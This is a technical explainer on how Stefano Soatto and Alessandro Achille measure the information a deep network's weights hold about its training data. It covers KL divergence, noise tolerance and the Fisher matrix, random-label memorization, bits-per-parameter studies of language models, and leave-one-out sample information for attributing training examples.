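# Stefano Soatto and Alessandro Achille on where information lives in a deep network's weights

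## What it means for fixed weights to hold information

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, usually with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an algorithm that takes many small steps. Each step is computed on a random batch of examples and is meant to lower the loss, a score of how badly the network's predictions fit the training data. The network still works if the data is deleted after training, so whatever it took from the examples must be in the weights. "Information in the weights" measures how much that is. Stefano Soatto and Alessandro Achille developed this measure from 2017 on, along with related measures for single examples and for deleted data, first at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and then at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

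Soatto is a vice president of applied science at AWS and a computer science professor on leave from UCLA, according to ENGenuity's *Alumnus Profile*. He met Achille in Pisa in 2015, when Achille was taking a master's degree in pure mathematics, and invited him to UCLA for a doctorate, according to Amazon Science's *I don't remember a time in my life when I wasn't interested*. Their work on weights began with *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017), a workshop paper that became a journal article a year later. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019), which they wrote with the mathematician Giovanni Paolini, gave the general definition of information in the weights.

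Most earlier work applying information theory to deep learning focused on activations, the outputs of a network's layers in response to a particular input. Weights are what remains of the inputs a network received in training, so one should examine them to learn whether the network has memorized its data, which examples shaped it, or whether a deletion worked. Achille and Soatto (2025) argue in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that a model which must solve unforeseen tasks should share as much information with its training data as possible, whereas classical learning theory favours sharing little.

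### Why the standard measures break down

In information theory, the surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p, and the entropy of a random quantity is its average surprise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (one bit), while tossing a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

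KL(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[log(Q / P)]

where E_Q means the average over outcomes drawn from Q. It has a concrete reading in terms of codes. Suppose someone designs the shortest possible code for messages drawn from P, and the messages then turn out to come from Q. The KL divergence is the extra length per message, in nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and the order matters. If Q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and P is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.37 nats; with the roles swapped it is 0.51.

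The mutual information between x and z, written I(x; z), is the KL divergence from the distribution of z before anyone has seen x to its distribution afterwards, averaged over x. It is zero if knowing x doesn't change the distribution of z.

All of these quantities require something to be random, but a trained network is one list of numbers produced from one dataset. Soatto and Achille (2019) raise this objection in their lecture slides, *The Emergence Theory of Representation Learning*: "the weights are fixed, and there is only one dataset!" If the weights are treated as a constant, they have zero entropy and zero mutual information with anything, which is absurd for a network that may be able to reproduce its training labels perfectly. Treating them as exact real numbers leads to the opposite absurdity because, as Paolini and Achille point out in *Structure of Learning Tasks and the Information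 in the Weights*, writing them down takes infinitely many digits.

Comparing two trained networks does not work either. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, note that practitioners usually fix the random seed, so training on a given dataset yields a single set of weights rather than a distribution. The KL divergence between two different outcomes of this kind is infinite, because each puts all its probability on one point and gives the other's point a probability of zero, which makes the logarithm of their ratio infinite. This happens whether the networks differ in every weight or only in the seventh decimal place of one, so the measure does not distinguish a trivial difference from a large one.

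Achille and Soatto restored the randomness in 2017 by treating the weights w as a random variable that depends on the starting point, the random steps of training and the dataset D that happened to be drawn. I(w; D) is then well defined. It is largest when the weights memorize the dataset and zero when they are constants or pure noise unrelated to it. But computing it requires the distribution of weights over every dataset that might have been drawn, which nobody has for a real network. It is also an average over possible networks, while the practical questions concern the one at hand.

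### Information as tolerance to noise

The solution is to add noise to the weights and measure how the loss changes. If adding noise to a weight doesn't change the loss, its exact value doesn't matter, and one could store it coarsely, randomize it or remove it. If a slight change raises the loss, one must store the weight to many digits.

The lecture slides illustrate this with a damaged sentence, "Thif is a vevy moisy party", which any English speaker can repair. They credit the method to Claude Shannon's 1951 study of printed English. Shannon had people predict the next letter of a text from the letters before it, but the same principle applies: what a reader can restore unaided did not need to be stored. The observation that some weights tolerate noise also predates this research programme. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used it in 1993 to describe networks more briefly, and Sepp Hochreiter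 and Jürgen Schmidhuber used it in 1997 to study "flat minima", settings of the weights around which the loss hardly rises.

What Achille and colleagues added in 2019 was a definition general enough to contain the earlier measures as special cases. It needs two distributions over the weights. One chooses the pre-distribution P before seeing the data. One chooses the post-distribution Q afterwards, typically as a cloud of noise around the trained weights. The complexity of the dataset is then

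C = E_Q[loss] + β · KL(Q ‖ P)

The first term is the average training loss with noise added to the weights. The second penalizes precision, because a narrow cloud takes more information to describe to someone who knows only P. The number β sets how much this penalty counts relative to the loss. Widening the cloud lowers the penalty but raises the loss. The information in the weights at level β is the KL divergence at the Q that minimizes C.

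For classifiers, the usual loss is itself a surprise, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, so it too is measured in nats. At β = 1, a nat of loss counts the same as a nat of information in the weights, and C has an interpretation due to Hinton and van Camp as the length of a message that transmits the weights together with the training labels. Achille and colleagues are wary of relying on this interpretation because the scheme is informative only if describing the weights takes far fewer nats than describing the labels alone. For 1,000 examples in ten equally common classes, the labels take 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,300 nats, and the description of millions of weights easily exceeds that. So they attach little meaning to any single value of the KL term and look at how it changes with β.

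They also warn that P and Q are choices of code, even though at β = 1 the formula is identical to the one used to train Bayesian neural networks, where P is a prior belief about the weights and Q approximates the belief after seeing the data. This doesn't require believing that the weights are random or Gaussian, or that repeated training runs would scatter them the way Q does. The weights are fixed after training, and Q is only a device for measuring how precisely those values need to be specified. Achille and colleagues liken the choice to that of a unit of measurement. The comparison is slightly too generous, because going from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same factor, while a new P can change which of two networks holds more information.

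### Choosing P by averaging over datasets

One choice of P leads back to Shannon. Suppose datasets come from some known distribution, and training on each dataset D gives its own Q. Write Q̄ for the average of all these Qs. For any P at all,

average of KL(Q ‖ P) over datasets = I(w; D) + KL(Q̄ ‖ P)

The last term is never negative and is zero when P = Q̄. The averaged distribution Q̄ therefore minimizes the expected code length, and the expected information in the weights then equals the mutual information between weights and data.

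Suppose there are two equally likely datasets, A and B, and a network with one weight. Training on A puts the weight near −1 and training on B puts it near +1, with so little noise that the two distributions don't overlap. Q̄ is an equal mixture of the two. After training on A, the density of Q is twice that of Q̄ everywhere the weight can fall, so the KL divergence is ln 2, and the same holds for B. The weight therefore holds 0.69 nats, or one bit, however finely the computer stores it, because reading it reveals only which of the two datasets was used. With a worse P that puts nine tenths of its probability on A's distribution and one tenth on B's, the average KL divergence rises to 1.20 nats. The excess of 0.51 nats is the KL divergence of a fair coin from a nine-to-one coin.

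With a real network, one has a single dataset and no list of the alternatives, and Achille and colleagues concede that the averaged P is generally unrealistic. In practice, one can fix a convenient P instead. The identity guarantees that the resulting value, averaged over datasets, is at least as large as the mutual information, but it doesn't show how much larger.

### Gaussian noise, the Fisher matrix and a single weight

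Gaussians are a convenient choice for P and Q. P is centred on zero with the same variance in every direction, and Q is centred on the trained weights with the covariance that minimises C. The result then depends on how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, which the Fisher information matrix approximates.

The Fisher matrix F measures how strongly a network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. For a small change δ (a list with one entry per weight), the KL divergence between the predictions before and after, averaged over inputs, is approximately ½ δᵀFδ. The diagonal entries of F describe weights changed one at a time, and the others describe pairs changed together. To compute F, one takes an input, draws a label y from the network's own predicted probabilities, and finds the gradient g of log p(y) with respect to the weights; F is the average of g gᵀ. This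 calculation doesn't use the true labels, but when a network predicts nearly all its training examples correctly, F closely approximates the curvature of the loss per example, so it can replace the curvature in the formula for the best noise.

The whole calculation fits on one line for a single weight. Let training end at w = 1, and let the loss near that point be

loss = constant + h(w − 1)²/2

where h is the curvature. Take P as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, take Q as a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance v, and set β = 1. The noise adds hv/2 to the average loss, and the KL divergence between these two Gaussians is (v − ln v)/2. So

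C = constant + hv/2 + (v − ln v)/2

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = 1/(h + 1). (Achille and colleagues omit the factor ½ in the quadratic loss, so their general formula carries extra factors of two.)

| Curvature h | Best noise variance v | Standard deviation | Information in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.31 nats |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.82 nats |

The weight in the steep valley tolerates only a tenth of a unit of noise, so it must be stored precisely and holds almost three times as much information. Paolini and Achille draw the same contrast for whole networks, whose weights must be specified exactly at a sharp minimum but can be encoded coarsely at a flat one.

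The example also shows how much the figure depends on the code. With β lowered to 0.01, which penalises precision less relative to loss, the steep weight holds 4.6 nats. With β kept at 1 but P widened to a variance of 100, it holds 4.1, and the figure grows without limit as P widens further. When h = 0, the weight has no effect on the loss and its best variance is 1, the same as P's, but the formula still gives half a nat. That half nat comes from centring Q on 1 while P is centred on 0, not from anything the training data require of the weight. If Q's centre could also move, it would move to 0 and the half nat would disappear.

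This leftover is the simplest instance of a general rule. When two Gaussians have the same covariance matrix S and their centres lie d apart, every term that compares their shapes cancels, and what remains is

KL = ½ dᵀS⁻¹d

In one dimension, this divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance. For two weights that differ by 0.2, it is 2 nats when the noise has variance 0.01 and 0.08 nats when the noise has variance 0.25. Unlike KL divergences in general, it is symmetric. It is also finite for any two networks, provided the noise reaches every direction in which they differ, so it allows the comparison that failed for bare weights. Harutyunyan and colleagues use it to compare a network with the one that training would have produced without a particular example. The same formula is used to check what remains in the weights after an attempt to remove data.

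## How much a network stores in total: random labels and Fisher information

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a standard image classifier can fit its training images perfectly even when their labels are random. Such labels have no connection to the images, so the network has to memorize them one by one, and the amount of information this requires can be calculated in advance. In the 2018 journal version of their first paper, Achille and Soatto used random labels to test information in the weights.

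### The part of the loss that rewards memorizing

They start by splitting the expected training loss into four terms. Let x be the training inputs, y their labels and w the weights, and let θ stand for the unknown rule that generates the data. A vertical bar means "given". Then

loss = H(y | x, θ) + I(θ; y | x, w) + KL(best predictions ‖ network's predictions) − I(y; w | x, θ)

The first term is the intrinsic error, the uncertainty that remains about the labels even when the rule is known. The next measures sufficiency. It is the information about the rule that the labels contain but the weights don't, and it falls to zero once the weights have captured all of it. The KL term measures efficiency by comparing the network's predictions with the best ones that the information in its weights would allow. The last term is the information the weights hold about the labels beyond what the rule explains,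 or memorized labels. This term is subtracted, so training can lower the loss just by memorizing.

Adding the last term back would fix this, but computing it requires θ. Achille and Soatto instead penalize I(w; D), which is at least as large, by minimizing loss + β · I(w; D). This penalty need not prevent learning, because information about the rule cannot exceed the entropy of θ, however many examples there are, while the information needed to memorize labels grows in proportion to the number of labels.

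With random labels in ten classes, a network that has memorized nothing has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, on each example. Memorizing one label removes that loss but adds 2.30 nats of information to the weights, which carries a penalty of β × 2.30. Memorization therefore lowers the sum of loss and penalty when β is below 1 and raises it when β is above 1, whatever the architecture or the size of the dataset. With true labels, one stored rule can reduce the loss on many examples. If a rule takes 1,000 nats and saves 2.30 nats on each of 30,000 images, storing it lowers the sum until β reaches 69.

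### The random-label experiment

Achille and Soatto could not compute I(w; D) for a real network, so they used an upper bound. They multiplied each weight by random noise, let training choose the noise level αᵢ for each weight, and took −½ Σ ln αᵢ as the information, up to a constant. They then trained a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the labels were random, the network went abruptly from fitting all the labels to fitting none near β = 1, for various dataset sizes. Two other networks, an All-CNN and a ResNet, showed a similar jump on 10,000 random labels. The jumps came somewhat below 1, as one would expect if the bound overstates the information needed to memorize the labels.

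They also measured the amount stored by fixing β at 0.1 and replacing a growing share of the labels on 30,000 images with random ones. Between all-true and all-random labels, the information in the weights rose by about 3 nats per example, or about 90,000 nats in total. Writing down 30,000 random labels takes about 69,000 nats (some 12 kilobytes), at 2.30 nats per label.

I would call that agreement in order of magnitude.

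The excess has at least two plausible sources. The bound overestimates the information stored, and at β = 0.1 an extra nat in the weights adds only a tenth of a nat to the loss, so training only weakly favors storing labels compactly. The network used for comparison, which fits true labels, also stores some information.

The number of weights is a poor guide to overfitting by comparison. When Achille and Soatto widened an All-CNN trained on true labels, its test error levelled off. When they varied β instead, the error followed the textbook curve, high at both extremes and lowest in between.

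### What low information does to the activations

The 2018 paper also connects stored information to what a network ignores. Call n a nuisance if it affects the input but carries no information about the label, like a smudge on a handwritten digit. If the activations z keep everything the input x reveals about the label y, then

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

so the less the activations hold about the input beyond what the label requires, the less they can hold about any nuisance.

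In a layer that computes activations z = Wx, multiplicative noise of strength α on every weight reduces the information z holds about the input x. Achille and Soatto prove that this information, plus a term for the dependence among the outputs, lies between g(α) and g(α) + c per output, where g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)) and c is at most 1 nat. The lower limit is 2.3 nats at α = 0.01 and 0.23 at α = 1. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs without heavy tails and roughly Gaussian outputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the first layer of an image classifier violates the assumption of uncorrelated inputs. For a stack of layers, the upper limit is the smallest one set by any single layer. It can be loose, because nobody knows how much information about x actually passes through that layer.

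As a check, they scattered ten small squares over each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset and trained classifiers at several values of β. A second network then predicted whether a given pattern of squares belonged with a given set of activations, which gave an estimate of I(z; n). The estimate fell as the information in the weights fell, while the information about the digit held steady. The estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate, and an inaccurate second network could also produce a low one.

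This claim about weights differs from the better-known claim about activations. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby argued in 2017 that networks first fit their data and then compress their activations. Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018, finding that the compression depended on which activation function the network used. Compression is also hard to define here, because the activations of a deterministic network can have infinite mutual information with the input.

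Achille and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only "effective" information, which is what remains after adding as much noise to the weights as possible without raising the loss too much. They accept that one can often reconstruct an image from a classifier's last layer. They claim only that the classifier does not use the surplus information, not that it is gone.

### A total from the curvature of the loss

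Their 2019 paper replaces multiplicative noise with Gaussians, and the one-weight calculation carries over to k weights. Write s² for the variance of P, w* for the trained weights and Σ for the covariance of Q. Near a minimum, noise raises the average loss by ½ tr(HΣ), where H is the matrix of curvatures and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The KL divergence is

½ [ tr(Σ)/s² + |w*|²/s² − k + k ln s² − ln|Σ| ]

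where |Σ| is the determinant. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the best noise,

Σ = β (H + (β/s²) I)⁻¹

with I the identity matrix, and substituting it back gives

information = ½ ln|H + (β/s²) I| + (k/2) ln(s²/β) + ½ [ |w*|²/s² + tr(Σ)/s² − k ]

The determinant is a product of curvatures, one for each principal direction of the valley around w*. A direction with curvature h contributes ½ ln(1 + s²h/β), minus a correction of at most half a nat. A flat direction contributes nothing, and doubling an already large curvature adds about 0.35 nats. The Fisher matrix again replaces the curvature, and it is multiplied by the number of examples N because H describes the total loss.

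As with the single weight, the total grows without limit as P's width s increases, because each curved direction adds ln s. The 2018 measure has a similar defect, since its P is not a proper distribution and its constant is arbitrary. The constant cancels when networks of the same design are compared, so differences between them, such as the rise of 3 nats per random label, are still meaningful. The constant does not affect the switch near β = 1 either, because adding a constant does not move a minimum.

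The choice of P also matters for generalization, the ability to do well on new data. A theorem of David McAllester's bounds the test loss by a multiple of

training loss per example + β · KL(Q ‖ P)/N

up to a small term for the confidence level. Achille and colleagues note that the bound becomes vacuous when P is improper.

### Why SGD might keep the total low

Few people train networks with an information penalty, so Achille and colleagues need another reason for real networks to store little. They find it in the noise of SGD. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the noise acts like a temperature T, proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. For a particle shaken equally in all directions, a classical result from physics gives the average time needed to escape a valley. It grows exponentially with the climb out divided by T, where one measures height by

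loss + (T/2) ln|F|

and F is the Fisher matrix. A sharp minimum sits higher on this scale than an equally good flat one, so the particle leaves it sooner. SGD's noise is far from equal in all directions, and the authors rely on later theory and on experiments for the general tendency towards flat regions.

From there, they derive an approximation of Shannon's measure, I(w; D), that rises with the curvature at the trained weights and with how far those weights move when the dataset changes slightly. Flatter minima and more stable training should both reduce it. They assume that datasets vary smoothly, that the weights nearly determine the dataset they came from, and that the Fisher matrix barely changes from one dataset to the next.

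The main experiment on a realistic network used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After 30 epochs (passes through the data), smaller batches produced lower Fisher information. Training on fewer of the ten classes also lowered it. Both results fit the theory, but the experiment plotted the trace of the Fisher matrix, whereas the formula for information uses the log-determinant. A lower trace can come with a higher log-determinant. For example, curvatures of 100 and 1 have a trace of 101, and half their log-determinant is 2.3 nats, while curvatures of 20 and 20 have a trace of only 40, but half their log-determinant is 3.0 nats. A low trace does limit how large the log-determinant can be, so the experiment is relevant evidence, though it does not measure the total information.

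The authors could compute Shannon's measure as well only in a toy model. The model estimated the mean of 100 numbers using a weight with several settings that give the same answer, some sharper than others. Smaller batches pushed the weight away from the sharp settings and lowered both measures. Shannon's measure was about 4 nats, while the Gaussian measure was between 4,000 and 5,000, even with the best Gaussian P. Dividing by the 100 examples, as McAllester's bound does, gives 0.04 nats for Shannon's measure and 40 or more for the Gaussian one, compared with a loss that the theorem caps at 1.

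The direction of this gap is certain, because no P can bring the average below the mutual information. Its size is harder to believe, because with a single weight and a best-fitting Gaussian P, 4,000 nats would mean that P is about e^4000 times wider than the noise.

### Rescaled and redundant weights

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the more basic objection that flatness depends on how one writes the weights down. Many networks use units that pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. In these networks, one can multiply all the weights in one layer by 10 and divide those in the next by 10 without changing any prediction. Curvature falls a hundredfold in the first layer and rises a hundredfold in the second, so a larger factor can make the trace as large as one likes. Half the log-determinant also changes, unless the two layers have the same number of weights.

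Achille and Soatto replied that they had proved only that flat minima have low information. The converse need not hold, so a sharp minimum that generalizes well is not a counterexample. This particular rescaling also makes no difference under their multiplicative noise, because the amount of noise a weight can tolerate depends on its squared value times its curvature, and that product stays the same, but the rescaling can make a difference under the fixed Gaussian P of 2019.

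Redundancy causes a different problem for formulas based on curvature. Near a minimum, a loss of w² stays below a small tolerance ε for weights within √ε of zero, while a loss of w⁴ does so within ε^(1/4), which is a much wider but still finite range. Because w⁴ has no curvature at zero, a formula based on curvature treats the weight as completely free. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, replace curvature with a "learning coefficient" from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with redundant parameters. The volume of weight settings with loss below ε shrinks as ε raised to this coefficient, which is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. For d weights without redundancy the coefficient is d/2, and redundancy lowers it. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some code has an excess length that grows, to leading order, as this coefficient times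 ln n for n examples, if the examples are independent and the model can represent their distribution exactly.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the coarseness reached with the model's estimated coefficient. The points lay close to a straight line over much of training, with an R² of 0.98. To estimate the coefficient, they randomly varied the weights near their trained values and averaged the rise in loss. This is still a test of noise tolerance, but the noise follows the shape of the loss valley. They warn that the estimates are sensitive to the settings used and probably differ from the true values.

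### Counting memorized bits in language models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing P by measuring memorization from a model's predictions. In *How much do language models memorize?*, they trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from 2,048 possibilities. One sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no general rule can shorten it. If a trained model's probabilities allow a shorter code, the model must have memorized the bits saved. Total memorization rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits (2.5 nats) per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

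These figures are lower limits, since better training might store more, whereas the information in the weights under a fixed P is, on average, an upper limit. Measured against these figures, the 2018 AlexNet used little of its capacity, because storing 30,000 random labels took about 100,000 bits, or 0.07 bits for each of its roughly 1.4 million weights.

Three studies show how much the figure depends on the set-up. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement on a whole model and on adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method to random labels. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used random 100-bit strings, some of which appeared far more often than others.

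| Study | What the model memorized | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 on average |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | random token sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | random token sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random bit strings | 0.5 to 1 |

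Training time probably explains part of the spread. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about 2 billion sequences, counting repeats. Nguyen and colleagues trained their larger models on about 50 million, and the loss was still falling when training ended. Tan and colleagues found that stopping at 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered measured capacity by 14 to 34%. Capacity also depends on where the trainable weights are. With about 37,000 of them, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored one and a half times as much as one on the attention layers. In most of these experiments, capacity grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, but the ratio is not always 3.6 bits per parameter.

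A model can also compress ordinary text by learning the language. Morris and colleagues therefore subtract what a reference model already predicts, and call the rest unintended memorization. This corresponds to the last term in the 2018 split of the loss, with the reference model in place of the unknown rule θ. In their experiments, unintended memorization grew until the model reached its capacity, then declined as the model began to generalize.

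Their figure implies that a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. One such model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 0.002 bits per token. A model can still store some passages almost whole when the average is this low, and Nguyen and colleagues point to production models that can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book.

The training method also affects how much of its capacity a model uses. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers of a training set. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the answers directly, stored 92% of the secrets' bits. A reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own attempts stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret to be rewarded for.

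### From limiting information to seeking it

The 2018 penalty discourages memorizing detail, and Achille and Soatto gave the opposite advice in 2025 because they made a different assumption about the world. In 2018, the useful information was capped at a fixed amount, the entropy of θ, so anything that kept growing with the dataset had to be memorization. In 2025, they assumed that the information past text shares with future text grows without limit, as a power of the text's length. They modeled a world with endlessly many fixed facts, most of them rarely mentioned, so a fact that looks like noise in one training set may be needed later.

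They measure the benefit in search time. For tasks where a program can check the answer, they prove that each bit of information the training data share with a solution halves that time, so ten useful bits make the search about 1,000 times faster. When memory is limited, a learner that sees its data as a stream needs extra room, because it must store facts before it knows which will recur. The theorem uses algorithmic information, which is defined by the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No procedure can compute that length in general, so the theorem gives a reason to want more information in the weights but no new way to measure how much is there.

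## How much one training example adds

Harutyunyan and colleagues, including Achille, Paolini and Soatto, scored each training example by comparing training with and without it, because a total for the whole network does not show which examples the information came from.

### From conditional information to a leave-one-out score

Suppose someone knows every training example except number i and then receives the trained weights. The starting point is how much the weights reveal about the missing example:

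KL( p(w | D) ‖ r(w | D₋ᵢ) )

Here D₋ᵢ is the dataset without example i, and p(w | D) is the distribution of weights that training on D produces. The distribution r averages over every example that could have stood in place i, so computing it would take a training run for each possible replacement. Swapping r for any other distribution can only raise the average divergence, by the same identity that made the averaged P the best choice for a whole network. Harutyunyan and colleagues swap in the result of training on D₋ᵢ and call the new quantity sample information:

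KL( p(w | D) ‖ p(w | D₋ᵢ) )

In a toy problem with 80 points, the original quantity was about 1.3 nats and the bound about 3.0.

The bound holds on average over the possible examples, but it can fail for a particular one. For example, if a model stores the mean of eleven numbers, all zero, leaving one out doesn't change the mean, so that number's score is zero. Yet anyone who knows the mean and the other ten numbers can work out the eleventh. The score measures what an example changed in the model, which suits attribution, but a low score does not guarantee privacy.

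To keep the divergence finite when the random seed is fixed, they imagine Gaussian noise with covariance S around both sets of weights, w and w₋ᵢ, which gives

sample information = ½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ)

S could be the scatter of SGD itself, if SGD behaves like a continuous diffusion that has settled around a minimum. This noise would be real, but the derivation assumes that removing an example does not change it.

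### Information that the network stores but does not use

The second measure, functional sample information, compares predictions:

functional sample information = average over inputs x of |f_w(x) − f_w₋ᵢ(x)|² / (2σ²)

where f_w(x) is the output of the network with weights w, and σ² is the variance of imagined noise on the outputs.

The two measures can differ. Suppose the corner pixel is black in every image of a dataset except one. Training on that image changes the weights attached to the corner, so someone who inspects them can tell that the image was in the dataset. In ordinary test images the corner is black, so those weights are multiplied by zero and the information they hold about the image does not affect any prediction.

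For small shifts, the functional score is approximately (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀF(w − w₋ᵢ)/(2σ²), where F is the Fisher matrix. This is the weight formula with S set to σ² times the inverse of F. In effect, it puts unlimited noise on directions that don't affect any prediction, such as the corner weights, and little noise on directions that strongly affect predictions. Most of the experiments use the functional score because it takes less computation, and they set σ to 1. The scores therefore rank examples, but their size in nats depends on this conventional choice of σ.

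### One odd number, then two

A model that learns the mean of its data and predicts that mean has one weight, and the two measures are equal for it. When 2σ² = 1, the score is the squared change in the mean.

| Data | Removed | Mean before and after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten zeros, one 11 | the 11 | 1 → 0 | 1 nat |
| Ten zeros, one 11 | one zero | 1 → 1.1 | 0.01 nats |
| Ten zeros, two 11s | one 11 | 1.83 → 1 | 0.69 nats |
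| Ten zeros, two 11s | both 11s | 1.83 → 0 | 3.36 nats |

Adding a second 11 lowers the score of the first, because the second still pulls the mean up when the first is removed. The pair scores 3.36, while the two separate scores add up to 1.39. Much of the gap comes from squaring, since doubling the shift from one 11 quadruples its score to 2.78. The rest comes from masking, because removing the first 11 moves the mean by only 0.83, and then removing the second moves it by 1.

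Masking also occurs in language models. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. For 100 of the questions, the records included the true answer and four versions of it with one token changed. Including a record in training lowered the model's loss on that record by an average of 1.41 if it was unique and 0.50 if it had near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers far more closely, with a text-overlap score of 0.36, against 0.07 for the unique ones. A privacy check that leaves out one record at a time would therefore pass the records that are easiest to extract.

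### Scores without retraining

Retraining once per example is too slow for most networks. Harutyunyan and colleagues replace the network with a linearized one, its straight-line approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (w − w₀)

The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input. With squared error as the loss, one can write down the result of gradient descent instead of running it. After time t with learning rate η, the prediction on x is

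f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) (Y − f₀(X))

X and Y are the training inputs and labels, so the last factor contains the errors at the start of training. The matrix K contains the dot product of the gradients for every pair of training examples, and K(x, X) contains the same products between x and each training input. A large entry means fitting one example also shifts the prediction on the other. The exponential factor gives the share of the error that training has removed by time t, so the formula also covers training that stops early.

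Leaving out an example means deleting its row and column from K and its label from Y. A standard matrix identity then gives the new inverse without recomputing it from scratch. The size of K depends on the number of examples and outputs, not the number of weights, so the method is manageable for large networks. The computation needed to score every example grows with the cube of the number of examples, which makes large datasets unmanageable.

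The group checked the shortcut by retraining several networks without each of 1,000 examples in turn. The table gives the correlation between the real and estimated changes in predictions. Weight decay here is a penalty that pulls weights back towards their starting values. Influence functions, an older shortcut, start from the trained weights instead.

| Network | Linearized, no decay | Influence functions, no decay | Linearized, with decay | Influence functions, with decay |
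|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network, handwritten 4s and 9s | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small convolutional network from scratch, same digits | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Same network, pretrained on letters | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, cats and dogs | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Linearization works when training barely moves the weights, as in very wide or pretrained networks. It fails for the small network trained from scratch. The correlation of 0.52 for ResNet-50 is harder to explain, since weight decay keeps the weights near their starting point and should help. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all exactly ten times too large would still score 1. The check is therefore better evidence for the ranking of examples than for the number of nats.

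Other methods can also score examples before training. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports informative scores from randomly initialized networks, particularly with TRAK, which uses random projections of gradients and improves with averaging over several networks.

### Wrong labels, rare classes and pruning

Harutyunyan and colleagues gave a tenth of the examples wrong labels, and those examples scored higher on average in all three tasks they tried. Rare kinds of examples also scored higher. In a dataset of pets and deer, the "pets" class contained 4,000 dogs and 200 cats, and the cats scored higher than the dogs, even though both had the same label.

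A high score means that the other data cannot replace the example, but it does not distinguish a rare, valuable example from a mistake. This matters when using the scores to prune a dataset. On the handwritten 4s and 9s, removing the lowest scorers reduced accuracy only slightly until about 80% of the data had been removed. Rescoring after every 5% helped, as one would expect if duplicates lower each other's scores. Beyond 80%, keeping only the highest scorers was worse than keeping only the lowest, because the few highest scorers left included outliers, while the network could still learn what a 4 looks like from the typical digits among the lowest.

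Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why the most accurate learner has to memorize outliers. When a kind of example appears only once in the data, the learner can't tell whether it is a fluke or a rare kind that will come up again, so it has to memorize both. In his model with 50,000 samples and 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank, about 17% of samples are the only one of their kind. Failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

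Feldman defines the memorization of an example as

Pr(correct label after training on D) − Pr(correct label after training on D₋ᵢ)

where both probabilities concern the example's own label and range over the real randomness of training. No imagined noise is necessary. But the definition covers only one prediction, whereas functional sample information averages over many inputs. If a network memorizes an odd image and nothing else changes, Feldman's measure is high and the functional score is near zero.

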